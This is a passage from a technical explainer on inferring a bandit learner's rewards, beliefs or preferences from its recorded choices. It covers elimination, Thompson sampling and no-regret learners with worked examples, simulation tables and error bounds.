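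Even so, T^(−1/4) is much better than in the casino, where an observer of an efficient learner needed a record about a billion times as long to halve the bound on the error. On a circle, some films are always almost as good as the best one, so the learner has to keep exploring to tell them apart. Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets* that on suitably curved sets, any learner whose regret grows no faster than √T must gather information about every direction of θ at a rate of at least √T. For well-separated options, an earlier result guarantees only that this information grows in proportion to log T.

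A learner must detect small changes in θ to keep its regret low. If θ turned by a small angle α and the learner didn't detect it, the learner would lose about α²/2 per round, or α²T/2 over T rounds. To keep its regret near √T, it has to detect a turn of about T^(−1/4), which requires enough exploration to estimate θ to roughly that accuracy.

### The lower bound for shared features

Guha and colleagues also proved that every estimator has an error of at least about √(d/T) in some cases. Their argument resembles the one with two casinos, except that the two versions differ by a small shift of θ in a random direction. On average, a single play gives only 1/d as much information about a random direction as about the option's own direction, so the bound rises with the number of features. The bound holds even if the observer sees the payoffs.

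As w grows, the estimator's error comes to depend on T in the same way as the lower bound. But the error grows in proportion to d, while the lower bound grows only as √d. On a circle, the gap is larger, because the estimator's error shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the lower bound like T^(−1/2).

When the options lie on a circle, the lower bound is probably the weak point. Güçlü and Bose (2024), in *Tangential Randomization in Linear Bandits (TRAiL)*, found that on smooth, curved sets the information about θ can't grow faster than the learner's regret. A play at an angle φ from the best option loses about φ²/2 in reward and provides information of order φ² about θ in the direction perpendicular to that option. A learner that keeps its regret near √T therefore gathers only about √T of this information, enough to estimate θ to within about T^(−1/4). Someone with the full log of payoffs couldn't do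 much better without outside information.

### Tests on simulated and real catalogues

In the simulations, each learner chose among 4,000 options drawn at random from the surface of one of three shapes. In three dimensions, these would be a diamond with flat faces and sharp corners, a sphere, and a cube with rounded edges. Guha and colleagues used three to eight features and ran each learner for three to six phases, with 100 trials of each combination.

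The error fell steadily as the records grew. On logarithmic scales, the slopes of error against record length for six, seven and eight features were between −0.41 and −0.49, so halving the error required a record about four to five and a half times as long. The theory guarantees a slope of only −0.25 on a sphere and guarantees nothing at the corner of a diamond, yet the slopes for the diamond were −0.45 or steeper. The records were evidently too short, or the samples too coarse, to test how the error depends on w.

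The next table compares the observer's error with the error in the learner's own final estimate of θ. Both errors are fractions of the length of θ, so an estimate of zero for every weight would give an error of 1.

| Features | Sphere: observer | Sphere: learner | Diamond: observer | Diamond: learner | Rounded cube: observer | Rounded cube: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.247 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
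| 4 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.352 | 0.097 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.108 | 0.004 | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.178 |
| 6 | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.499 | 0.401 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
| 7 | 0.247 | 0.391 | 0.551 | 0.586 | 0.324 | 0.451 |
| 8 | 0.281 | 1.136 | 0.587 | 1.392 | 0.379 | 0.722 |

With seven or eight features, the observer had a smaller error than the learner on all three shapes, despite never seeing a payoff.

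Guha and colleagues ran further tests with features from two real sets of ratings. MovieLens contains 25 million ratings of 60,000 films by 160,000 people, and the Amazon set contains 130,000 ratings of 70,000 pieces of digital music by 101,000 people. From each set, they sampled 6,000 people and 4,000 items. They then used matrix factorization, a standard technique that finds a short list of features for each item and a matching list of weights for each person that together reproduce the known ratings. They simulated a learner that recommended items for six phases for each of ten random people, and averaged the errors.

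| Features | MovieLens: observer | MovieLens: learner | Amazon: observer | Amazon: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.364 | 0.140 | 0.429 | 0.366 |
| 8 | 0.503 | 0.463 | 0.396 | 0.595 |

These results are weaker. The observer did better than the learner only once, on the Amazon data with eight features. With two features on MovieLens, its error was more than 70 times the learner's. The simulated ratings came from the same linear formula that the observer assumed, so the tests can't show whether real tastes fit it. The Amazon features may have little to do with music, because a uniformly random sample of that size would contain only about 440 ratings for its 6,000 people.

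### Why the observer sometimes beats the learner

Guha and colleagues give the observer the list of options still active in each phase, the best option and that option's reward. This is a lot of help, because the learner itself has to find out which option is best, and the record of choices doesn't directly show which options are still active. With eight features, a sampling plan needs at most 36 different options, so most of the other options go unplayed whether or not the learner has removed them.

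When the options are points on a sphere, the best option and its reward are almost enough to determine θ without any record. The best point on a full sphere lies in the same direction as θ, as the best film did on the circle, and its reward gives the length of θ. With 4,000 random points, the best one is only close to that direction. An observer who ignored the record and multiplied the best option's features by its reward would have an average error of about 0.25 with six features, 0.32 with seven and 0.37 with eight.

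With seven or eight features, this shortcut already beats the learner, whose errors are 0.391 and 1.136. With six or fewer, the learner does better than both the shortcut and the observer who uses the record. The extra information can therefore account for the observer's advantage on the sphere. Using the record still reduces the error from 0.37 to 0.281 with eight features and from 0.25 to 0.138 with six.

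The comparison also makes the observer look better than it should, because the learner's final estimate of θ is poor. With eight features, the learner's error on both the diamond and the sphere is greater than 1, so it would have done better to estimate zero for every weight. The learner uses only the payoffs from the last phase, and the options left in that phase may all point in similar directions. Its plan ensures accurate reward estimates for those options, which is all it needs to choose between them, but not accurate weights in directions that no longer affect the choice. The observer's estimate avoids most of the noise in the payoffs because the rewards it assigns don't include them. A fairer comparison would also give the learner the best option and its reward, and let it use the payoffs from every phase.

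The observer can do without some of the help more easily. Guha and colleagues suggest that the observer could use the most frequently played option in place of the best one, and estimate rewards only relative to the best. Their estimator assigns every chosen option the same reward, so an error in μ* changes all the weights by the same factor. As long as the assigned reward stays positive, the ratios between the weights don't change, and neither does the ranking of the films in the catalogue.

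The list of active options and the learner's exact rule are harder to replace. The observer needs the learner's value of ι to assign the rewards. The method is also restricted to phased elimination, which is less popular in practice than the linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. Guha and colleagues call this restriction a fundamental limitation of their work. Petriconi and colleagues have since relaxed the need for an exact rule by studying learners that randomize.

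## A learner that randomizes according to its beliefs

Elimination and UCB learners choose by a fixed comparison, so an observer can infer from each choice which side of the comparison was larger. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses partly at random, so the observer can't infer anything as definite. The learner plays each option with the probability, under its current beliefs, that the option is the best one.

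The learner draws a random value for each option from its beliefs and plays the option with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each option with the same probability that it assigns to that option being the best, without having to calculate that probability.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded on 600 of 1,000 plays, the second on 400 of 1,000, and the third on 2 of 5. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third have the same average, but the learner has played the second often enough to be nearly certain it isn't the best. An observer therefore can't infer the learner's estimates from how often it plays each option without accounting for how uncertain the learner is about each.

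### Believed gaps and true gaps

Petriconi and colleagues try to recover the gaps the learner believes exist at each moment. They measure each gap against the option the learner played most often in the whole record, because the observer can't be sure which option is truly best.

Their main argument for this target is that the learner's beliefs drive its choices, and the true rewards affect those choices only through the beliefs. They also note that, for an efficient learner, the error in recovering the true rewards can shrink no faster than 1/√(log T). A second learner could also start from the believed gaps and try to do better than the first.

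As with UCB and elimination learners, the observer can treat a believed gap as an estimate of the true one, but must then add the learner's own error to the error of the inference. Petriconi and colleagues state that, without additional information, beliefs are the only reward-related quantities an observer can learn from the actions. That is too strong if it means that the record carries no information about the true gaps.

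That error is largest when the learner has played an option only a few times, and it tends to go in one direction. Nie and colleagues included Thompson sampling in their work on averages that run too low. In 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds with five options, at least four of the five averages were below their true values in 33% of runs. If each average had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, this would have happened in 19% of runs. The average of the option chosen as the reference can instead be too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* proves that this can happen when an option is picked after looking at the data.

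Beliefs are also unreliable when two options are equally good. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds with two identical options. The first option's share of plays was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so in some runs the learner nearly abandoned one of the options. Ordinary confidence intervals around the learner's averages missed the true values too often.

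To fix this, Halder and colleagues make the learner less certain by multiplying the variance of its beliefs by a factor that grows slowly with T. They prove that the averages then behave like those of an ordinary sample, provided no more than two options tie for best. The factor was about 9.7 in their simulation with four options. In the long run, the learner also plays inferior options more often by the same factor.

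### Working backwards from a probability

With two options and bell-curve beliefs, the probability that a Thompson learner plays the first has a simple formula, which *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* uses to model choices. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the learner's estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of its beliefs, the probability is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

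where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With more options there is no formula this simple, because every option has to beat all the others at once. Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*, approximate the answer by replacing the best of the rivals with a fixed threshold κ. Petriconi and colleagues generalize this into a family of learners that play option a with probability

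q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a).

Here v is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When v is Φ, q_a is the probability that option a is worth more than κ.

The observer needs to know v, the variance of the learner's initial beliefs (σ₀²) and the variance of the noise in the payoffs (α²). If the learner starts with separate bell-curve beliefs about each option and assumes bell-curve noise, then after n_a plays of option a

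σ_a² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n_a/α²).

This formula doesn't include the payoffs, so the observer can work out the learner's uncertainty from its choices alone. That isn't true of every Thompson learner. The learner in Russo and colleagues' example has a different kind of belief, suited to payoffs of one coin or nothing, and its uncertainty depends on how many plays have paid.

If the observer also knows the probabilities q, three steps recover the believed gaps:

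1. Apply the inverse of v to each probability. This gives z_a = (μ_a − κ)/σ_a.
2. Multiply by σ_a, which gives μ_a − κ.
3. Subtract the result for option a from the result for the reference option. The threshold κ cancels and leaves the believed gap, μ_ref − μ_a.

Suppose the friend is choosing between machines A and B, which truly pay on 70% and 40% of plays. The friend follows this rule with v = Φ, assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and began with beliefs centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A has paid on 109 of 156 plays and B on 3 of 6. The friend now believes A is worth 0.70 and B 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.2.

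The threshold that makes the two probabilities add up to 1 is 0.667. A is 0.833 standard deviations above it and B is 0.833 below, so the friend plays A with probability 79.8% and B with probability 20.2%. An observer who knows these probabilities applies the inverse of Φ and gets 0.833 and −0.833. Multiplying by the standard deviations, 0.04 and 0.2, gives 0.033 and −0.167, which differ by 0.20. This is exactly the gap the friend believes in, but it is smaller than the true gap of 0.30 because the friend was a little lucky with B.

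A wrong assumption about the noise affects the estimate much more than a wrong assumption about the friend's initial beliefs. If the observer thought the noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the estimated gap would be 0.38, and more plays wouldn't correct the mistake. If the observer assumed an initial variance for B that was four times too large or too small, the estimate would stay between 0.19 and 0.21. Petriconi and colleagues tested errors of this size in simulations with four options and found that the resulting errors in the gaps were largest early on and generally shrank with more plays.

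### How close the rule is to Thompson sampling

An observer who applies this method to a true Thompson learner gets a biased answer. With two options and v = Φ, the approximate rule divides the gap by σ₁ + σ₂, while Thompson sampling divides it by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is smaller. A Thompson learner with the friend's beliefs would play A with probability 83.7%, so the observer would estimate a gap of 0.235 instead of 0.20. The overestimate reaches 41% when the learner is equally uncertain about both options. With two options, the observer can avoid this error by using the exact formula.

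Petriconi and colleagues consider two versions of v. One is Φ. The other is

Ψ(x) = exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)² / 8),

which comes from a method that O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, designed to keep regret low. With Ψ, regret averaged over the learner's initial beliefs grows no faster than about √(KT), where K is the number of options. Nobody has established such a guarantee for Φ, but Φ imitates Thompson sampling better. Menet and colleagues compared both with the true Thompson probabilities on five sets of problems, including tuning the controller of a simulated drone. They measured the largest difference in the probability that two rules give to any group of options. It averaged between 5% and 14% for Φ, and between 6% and 37% for Ψ.

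An observer who assumes the wrong curve can misestimate the gap even when they know the probabilities exactly. If the friend in the example follows Φ but the observer inverts Ψ, the observer estimates a gap of 0.28 instead of 0.20.

People may not follow either curve. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* models the probability that a person chooses one of two options as Φ of a weighted sum of three terms: the difference in believed value, the difference in uncertainty, and the Thompson term, which is the difference in value divided by the total uncertainty. Someone who gives weight to the difference in uncertainty will try an unfamiliar machine partly because it is unfamiliar. The inversion would attribute those plays to a high believed value, and so would make the machine's gap look too small.

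### Estimating probabilities from choices

The calculation starts from the probability that the friend plays B, but the observer sees only whether the friend played B. The observer can infer almost nothing about that probability from one choice, and the probability changes as the friend learns.

The problem is easier if the learner updates its beliefs only occasionally. Suppose the friend plays 100 rounds between updates, with the same probabilities each time. The observer can estimate the gap from the share of plays that went to A, which will typically be within 4 percentage points of 79.8%. The estimate is uncertain by about 0.034, and quadrupling the batch halves that uncertainty. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that Thompson learners typically do update in batches, because feedback arrives with a delay.

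Petriconi and colleagues prove how accurate these shares are. If the record consists of M batches of b rounds each, then with probability 1 − δ every estimated probability, for every option and batch, is within

η = √(log(2KM/δ) / (2b))

of the truth. For four options, 20,000 rounds and 95% confidence, η is 0.094 with batches of 500, 0.064 with batches of 1,000 and 0.043 with batches of 2,000. Larger batches give the observer better estimates, but they slow down the learner, which has to keep its old probabilities for longer.

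Without batches, the observer needs a model of how the probabilities change over time. One could fit such a model to the whole record, and *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) estimates changing beliefs in a related way. Petriconi and colleagues tried a simpler method, estimating each option's probability by its share of the previous 20, 50 or 100 choices. They offer no guarantee for this method, because the probabilities may change within the window. In their simulations, the error generally shrank as the learner's behavior stabilized. Short windows give very noisy estimates. If the learner plays an option half the time, that option's share of 20 choices is typically off by 11 percentage points.

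### Which rounds are usable

Once the learner is nearly certain, even a good estimate of the probability doesn't help the observer estimate the gap. Suppose the friend has played A 10,000 times and B 40 times, and believes the gap is 0.3. The chance of playing B is then about 1 in 6,000. A batch of 1,000 rounds will probably contain no plays of B, so the observer would estimate the probability as zero. The inverse of Φ at zero is minus infinity, so the estimated gap would be infinite.

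Petriconi and colleagues therefore use a round only if the learner plays an option other than the reference option, and the probabilities of that option and of the reference option are both at least γ, a threshold below 1/2. For each curve, the table shows the largest factor by which its inverse can multiply a small error in a probability between γ and 1 − γ.

| Threshold γ | Inverse of Φ | Inverse of Ψ |
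|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 13.9 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 362 |

A higher threshold makes the inversion more stable but leaves far fewer rounds to invert. With γ = 0.2 and v = Φ, a play of B is usable only while the believed gap is less than 0.84 × (σ_A + σ_B). If the friend's beliefs were accurate and A were already familiar, B would stop being usable after about three plays.

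In the worked example, B is still just usable after six plays because the friend overrates it. If the friend had believed the gap was its true value of 0.3, the probability of playing B would have been 10.6%, below the threshold. Usable rounds therefore tend to come when the learner overrates an option. An observer who wants the true gap would do better to use the option's play count over the whole record, which gives a consistent estimate for a Thompson learner with known settings.

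### The error bounds

The theorems limit a quantity E, which is the sum of the errors in the believed gaps on the usable rounds, divided by T. Suppose every estimated probability is within η of the truth, 2η is less than γ, and the learner's initial variances are at most 1. For a learner that follows the rule exactly,

E ≤ c × η × [((√2 α + 1)√I + 2α)/√T + (S + 1)/T].

The factor c is the largest slope of the inverse curve between γ − 2η and 1 − γ + 2η, so c × η is the error in the probabilities after the inversion magnifies it. S is the number of times the learner played anything other than the reference option. I is the most information that T payoffs could provide about the rewards, and it grows only logarithmically with T. The bracket shrinks over time because the learner becomes less uncertain and explores less.

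With batches of b rounds, the 1 next to √2 α becomes √b, and the final fraction becomes (S + b(1 + min(1, α)))/T. This guarantee is very loose at realistic sizes. For a learner that follows Ψ, with four options, α = 1, T = 20,000, b = 1,000 and γ = 0.3, the bound is at least 0.49, while the best and worst options in the experiments are only 1 apart.

For a learner that only approximates the rule, Petriconi and colleagues add two kinds of mismatch, both measured on the same history of choices and payoffs. Let ε be the largest difference between the learner's choice probabilities and those of the rule, and let ε̃ be the largest difference between their believed gaps. If the observer knows the learner's true probabilities and 2ε is less than γ, then

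E ≤ c × ε × [the same bracket as for the exact learner] + ε̃,

with c now calculated using ε in place of η. For a Thompson learner ε̃ is zero, because it forms its beliefs in the same way as the rule and differs only in how it acts on them. With two options and v = Φ, ε is never more than about 0.083.

### Simulated learners

The main experiments used 100 simulations, with four options worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The noise and the learner's initial beliefs about each option both had a variance of 1.

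In one experiment, a learner that followed Ψ made 20,000 choices in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000, and the observer estimated its choice probabilities from how often it chose each option in each batch. As expected, raising γ made the inversion more stable but reduced the number of usable rounds. Larger batches improved the estimated probabilities. When the observer had the exact probabilities, the method recovered the believed gaps perfectly.

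The other experiment tested learners that don't follow the rule exactly, over 2,000 rounds with γ = 0.4. Besides Thompson sampling, it included two methods that work from plain averages. Maillard sampling plays an option less often the larger its estimated gap and the more times the learner has tried it. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration adds random noise to each average, with less noise for familiar options, and plays the option with the highest total. The observer had each learner's exact probabilities, which nobody could obtain from a single record of choices. Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which 2ε was less than γ, so the averaged results leave out the runs where the rule fitted worst.

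Inverting Ψ gave the largest errors for Maillard sampling, followed by Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and then Thompson sampling. The order was the same with two options. Inverting Φ instead visibly reduced the errors for Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and Thompson sampling, consistent with Menet and colleagues' finding that Φ is closer to Thompson sampling.

### An error that shrinks when the learner stops exploring

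E is the average error on usable rounds multiplied by the share of all rounds that are usable. Suppose 50 of the first 100 rounds in a record are usable, with an average error of 0.10, and the learner then plays A forever.

| Rounds in the record | Share of rounds usable | Average error on usable rounds | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 20,000 | 0.25% | 0.10 | 0.00025 |

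E falls by a factor of 200, although the observer has learned nothing since round 100. If a no-regret learner's beliefs stay within fixed limits, E also goes to zero for an observer who ignores the record and always answers "zero". The bound for approximate learners has the same weakness, since it allows E to go to zero for a Thompson learner even if the observer overestimates every gap by 41%.

Petriconi and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the learner determines which rounds are usable, so the observer can't improve E by picking easy ones. This makes E a fair way to compare two observers of the same record, but a poor way to compare learners, record lengths or thresholds, because all three affect the share of usable rounds.

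Petriconi and colleagues also report the average error on usable rounds by itself, which is less encouraging. In the experiment with 2,000 rounds, it levelled off once the learners had settled on an option, while E kept falling. So for learners that don't follow the assumed rule, some error remains however long they are watched. With eight options, very few rounds had two options with probabilities of at least 0.4, so E was tiny and the average error was erratic. They warn against reading these small values of E as better inversion. When they inverted Φ for Maillard sampling with eight options, only three of the 100 runs met the condition for inclusion.

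An average error also needs a baseline, because the believed gaps are small on usable rounds. For a learner that follows Φ, a threshold of 0.4 limits the believed gap to about 0.25 × (σ_ref + σ_a), which is 0.15 after ten plays of each option in these experiments. An observer who always guessed a gap of zero would be off by no more than that, so an average error of 0.1 would be a modest achievement.

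An observer who answers "zero" does even better in the batched experiment. The learner starts with the same beliefs about all four options, so every believed gap is exactly zero and it plays each option a quarter of the time in the first batch. With batches of 1,000, it has played each option about 250 times by the first update, and the probability of playing the second-best option then typically drops to about 4%. At γ = 0.2, nearly all the usable rounds therefore come from the first batch. Answering "zero" is exactly right for that batch, while inverting the shares typically gives an error of about 0.07.

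## A learner known only to do well in the long run

Someone watching a friend in a casino may be confident that the friend learns well without knowing how. Petriconi and colleagues allowed for some of this ignorance, but their observer still had to estimate the learner's choice probabilities and assume a curve that produced them. An observer who knows less may have only a limit on the learner's regret, such as at most 600 coins in 100,000 rounds.

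### What a limit on regret reveals

Take the record with 98,500 plays of A, 1,200 of B and 300 of C. If A is the best machine and the friend lost at most 600 coins, then

1,200 × (gap of B) + 300 × (gap of C) ≤ 600.

B's gap is therefore at most 0.5 coins. The bound on C's gap is 2 coins, which is uninformative because a play pays at most one coin. Both gaps could be zero. The record doesn't prove that A is best, but if another machine is better, the difference is at most 600/98,500, or about 0.006 coins.

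Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this kind of reasoning to several imperfect agents at once. Each agent has a known limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best, and the observer keeps only the rewards under which every agent stays within its limit. Adding an agent can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. A reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, because no behaviour falls short under it, so excluding it requires extra criteria.

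Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can achieve against any no-regret learner. The observer announces an estimate of the rewards in every round, based on the choices so far, and they score these estimates in three ways:

- **Choosing well.** Someone acts on the observer's latest estimate in every round, and the score is the total reward they lose. This is the "best-response distance".
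- **Predicting a noisily rational agent.** The score is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choice probabilities that the estimated rewards and the true rewards would give such an agent.
- **Knowing the values.** The score is the largest error in any option's reward, added up over the rounds.

The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average error goes to zero. (Announcing an estimate every round is hardly more demanding than announcing one at the end. They show that for most measures, converting between the two costs at most a factor of log T.)

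With a no-regret learner, the observer can succeed at choosing well but not at estimating the rewards. The proof uses a learner who plays machine A in every round. This learner has no regret if A pays 1 coin and the other two machines pay nothing, and also has none if all three pay 1/3 of a coin. A's reward differs by 2/3 of a coin between the two cases, so in every round the observer's estimate of it is off by at least 1/3 of a coin in one of them.

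The conclusion also holds for a learner that does well in every casino, so it survives the possible objection that this learner is really an expert who would do terribly where B is best. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' setting, each option always pays the same amount, so a friend can try every machine once and then stay with the best. This friend loses at most two coins in any three-machine casino, and their record is A, B, C, A, A, A and so on whether B is worth 0.4 or 0.69. When payoffs are random, the friend can use explore-then-commit instead, as Guo and colleagues pointed out.

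### Choosing well without knowing the values

In the successful method, the observer announces a reward of 1 for the learner's most recent action and 0 for every other action. Anyone who acts on these rewards copies the learner one round late, so if the learner's regret is at most f(T), theirs is at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 accounts for the first round, when they have to guess.

Copying the learner's last choice reproduces all of its exploration, but an observer can do better. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) studied free riders, who let others do the exploring, such as a diner who only visits restaurants that others have already tested. When everyone has the same tastes, a free rider who sees only how often another person has chosen each option can keep their total regret below a fixed limit, however long they play,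 which no learner can do alone. This requires the other person's total regret to be small compared with the number of rounds in nearly every run, as it is for UCB learners.

In the casino, this means playing whichever machine the friend has played most. The free rider may win more coins than the friend but still won't know whether B is nearly as good as A. Jung and colleagues proved that if the two people have different tastes, the free rider needs to see the other person's tastes and payoffs, as well as their choices, to beat logarithmic regret.

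Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the copying method to tasks with many states by repeating the learner's last action in each state. They bound the observer's loss by f(T) plus the number of states. This bound can't hold for every task, because their measure replays the task from the beginning and some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a learner faces two doors with no way back. One leads to a room that pays a coin per round, and the other leads to a room that pays nothing. The learner knows which door to take and has zero regret. The observer has to guess before seeing the learner's first move, and a wrong guess loses every coin in the run. With zero regret and three states, the bound allows a loss of only three coins.

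### An observer who can interfere

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer would gain by acting as well as watching, as the robot of Chan and colleagues did. One result for games is discouraging. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied a player who repeatedly plays against a no-regret learner and wants to steer it towards a favourable response. The player doesn't know the learner's payoffs, but can try different moves and watch what happens.

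They found two versions of the learner's payoffs such that, even if the player knows one of them is correct, every strategy fails against some no-regret learner in one version. The player then earns a fixed amount less per round than a player who knew the payoffs could secure. Unlike the expert in Amin and Singh's experiments, a no-regret learner only has to respond well on average, so it can sometimes respond misleadingly while the player is experimenting.

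Zhang and colleagues could recover the payoffs once they assumed more about the learner. For example, the payoffs can be recovered if the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that currently has the higher payoff, or if the player knows the learner's update formula and step sizes.

### A noisy learner whose estimates improve

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other model, a noisily rational agent also learns. In each round the learner has an estimate of every option's reward and follows the Boltzmann model as if the estimates were true. The noise level β stays fixed while the estimates improve. The sum over T rounds of the largest error in each round's estimates must grow more slowly than T, for example like √T.

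The observer ignores the order of the choices and infers the gaps between rewards from each option's share of the choices so far, as it would for an ordinary noisily rational agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer also knows the sum of the rewards, which fixes their level.

Suppose β is 5 and the friend believes for 1,000 rounds that all three machines are equally good, then learns the true values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The true gaps are 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, but after 10,000 rounds the observer would typically infer 0.27 and 0.48. After 100,000 rounds, the first 1,000 are a much smaller share of the record, and the observer would typically infer 0.297 and 0.584. Dropping those first 1,000 rounds would remove this error.

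By the theorem, if the total error in the learner's estimates grows like √T, so does the total error in the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor. Each round's error is therefore of order 1/√t. The bound also contains 1/κ, where κ is the smallest share of choices that any option gets. In this example that is C's 3.9%, so 1/κ is about 26. After 10,000 rounds, the part of the bound that allows for luck in the friend's choices is 0.54 coins at 95% confidence, although that luck typically shifts C's gap by only 0.01.

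This problem is worse when the learner is less noisy. With β at 20, the friend would play C about six times in a million rounds, and the observer would have almost no data for estimating C.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to this learner because it isn't a no-regret learner. Even after the friend has learned the exact values, they keep playing B and C at a steady rate and lose about 76 coins per thousand rounds. The observer infers the gaps from these mistakes, which never stop. Learning hinders the observer in this model because it distorts the early part of the record.

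In tasks with many states, the observer applies the same calculation in each state. This recovers the value of each action, including the rewards that follow it, with a total error of order √T times the number of states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues weight each state's error by the square root of the share of time the learner has spent there, so errors in rarely visited states count for little.

They list the other two measures as open problems for this learner, and conjecture that the total divergence can be kept to order β√(KT), where K is the number of options. Without states, their theorem already implies weaker bounds on both measures. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 2e, and the divergence is at most 2βe. Both totals are therefore also of order √T once the learner has tried every option. It is still unknown whether the factor 1/κ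 can be removed.

They also state that a bound of f(T) on the divergence would give a bound of the same order on the reward lost. Their proof supports only a bound of √(T × f(T)), which is T^(3/4) if the conjecture is true. The difference matters when two options are nearly equal, because a tiny error in the probabilities can change which one ranks higher. The work is entirely theoretical.

### When the options change every round

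All of these learners choose from the same options in every round. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees information about the round, called the context, and the payoffs depend on it. In the linear version, the context is a list of features for each option available that round. A service that recommends films from a fixed catalogue faces an ordinary linear bandit, but one that recommends a film showing in cinemas tonight faces a contextual one, because the programmes change daily.

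With this change, an observer can infer much more from a learner that has settled. Suppose the service already knows the viewer's weights, 0.8 for suspense and 0.6 for humour. One evening it must choose between a film that scores 0.9 for suspense and 0.2 for humour and one that scores 0.5 and 0.8. It recommends the second, which shows that the weight on humour is at least 0.67 times the weight on suspense. The next evening it recommends a film that scores 0.8 and 0.3 over one that scores 0.4 and 0.8, which shows that the ratio of humour to suspense is at most 0.8. The two choices together place the ratio between 0.67 and 0.8, and the true ratio is 0.75.

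The observer learns only the direction of the weights. Doubling both weights would change no recommendation, so the observer can't determine the scale of the viewer's enjoyment. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, a 2026 paper on inferring hidden weights from choices, adds that an observer can't accurately infer components of the weights that never affect the best choice. For example, if all the films last two hours, the observer can't tell whether the viewer likes long films.

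Changing prices reveal more, because prices are in coins. Suppose each machine in the casino posts a fee that changes every round. If the friend plays A when it costs 0.25 more than B, but switches to B when A costs 0.35 more, then A is worth between 0.25 and 0.35 coins more than B. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, used this to predict how advertisers would respond to changes in an online auction. (Other researchers have used low regret to estimate what bidders think an advertisement is worth.)

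A learner sometimes chooses badly, so an observer can't draw conclusions from a single choice. Alaei and colleagues therefore keep every set of values under which the learner's total regret would have stayed within its known limit. Suppose the friend has chosen B 1,000 times when A cost 0.35 more. If A were really worth 0.45 more than B, the friend would have lost 100 coins through those choices. An observer who knows that the friend lost at most 50 coins can rule out a difference of 0.45.

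To predict the next choice, their observer picks the option that would be best under the largest share of the remaining values. If the agent's regret is at most f(T), the regret of these predictions is at most of order

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T,

where k is the number of options. They assume nothing else about the learner and use the whole record. But the guarantee is very weak at ordinary sizes. With three options, 100,000 rounds and a learner who loses 106 coins, the formula gives about 100,000 coins, or one per round, before multiplying by its constant. Some loss is unavoidable even when the agent never errs. If prices make two untested options affordable for the first time, the observer can only guess between them, and Alaei and colleagues show that such guesses can cost k/4 in total.

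### Throwing away the early rounds

*Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) takes a more direct approach to contextual bandits. The observer discards the first m rounds, when the learner was still exploring, and looks for the weights that best reproduce the remaining choices. The observer judges the weights by the average reward someone would lose by using them in new rounds.

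Let η be the highest probability, in any situation after round m, that the learner fails to choose the best option. Kong and colleagues' method requires η to be below one half. Above that level, the learner could favour one wrong option over the best one, and an observer who imitates it would learn the wrong preference. With 200 options, the condition is stricter than necessary, because their argument requires only that the learner choose the best option more often than any other single option.

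The error bound comes from four steps. Let L = T − m be the number of rounds kept, d the number of features and K the number of options.

1. Weights that pick the best option in some situation agree with the learner at least 1 − η of the time there. Weights that pick anything else agree at most η of the time. Every wrong pick therefore raises the expected rate of disagreement by at least 1 − 2η. If η is 0.2, the increase is at least 0.6.
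2. The observer measures disagreement on only L rounds, so luck distorts it. Countless weights are possible, but many of them pick the same options, and the number of different patterns of picks over L rounds is only about L raised to a power of order d log K. This is few enough that, very probably, every measured rate is within about ε = √(d log K × log L / L) of the true one.
3. The best-fitting weights have a measured rate no higher than that of the true weights. Their true rate can therefore be higher by at most 2ε.
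4. Dividing by the cost of a wrong pick, the best-fitting weights choose wrongly with probability at most 2ε/(1 − 2η).

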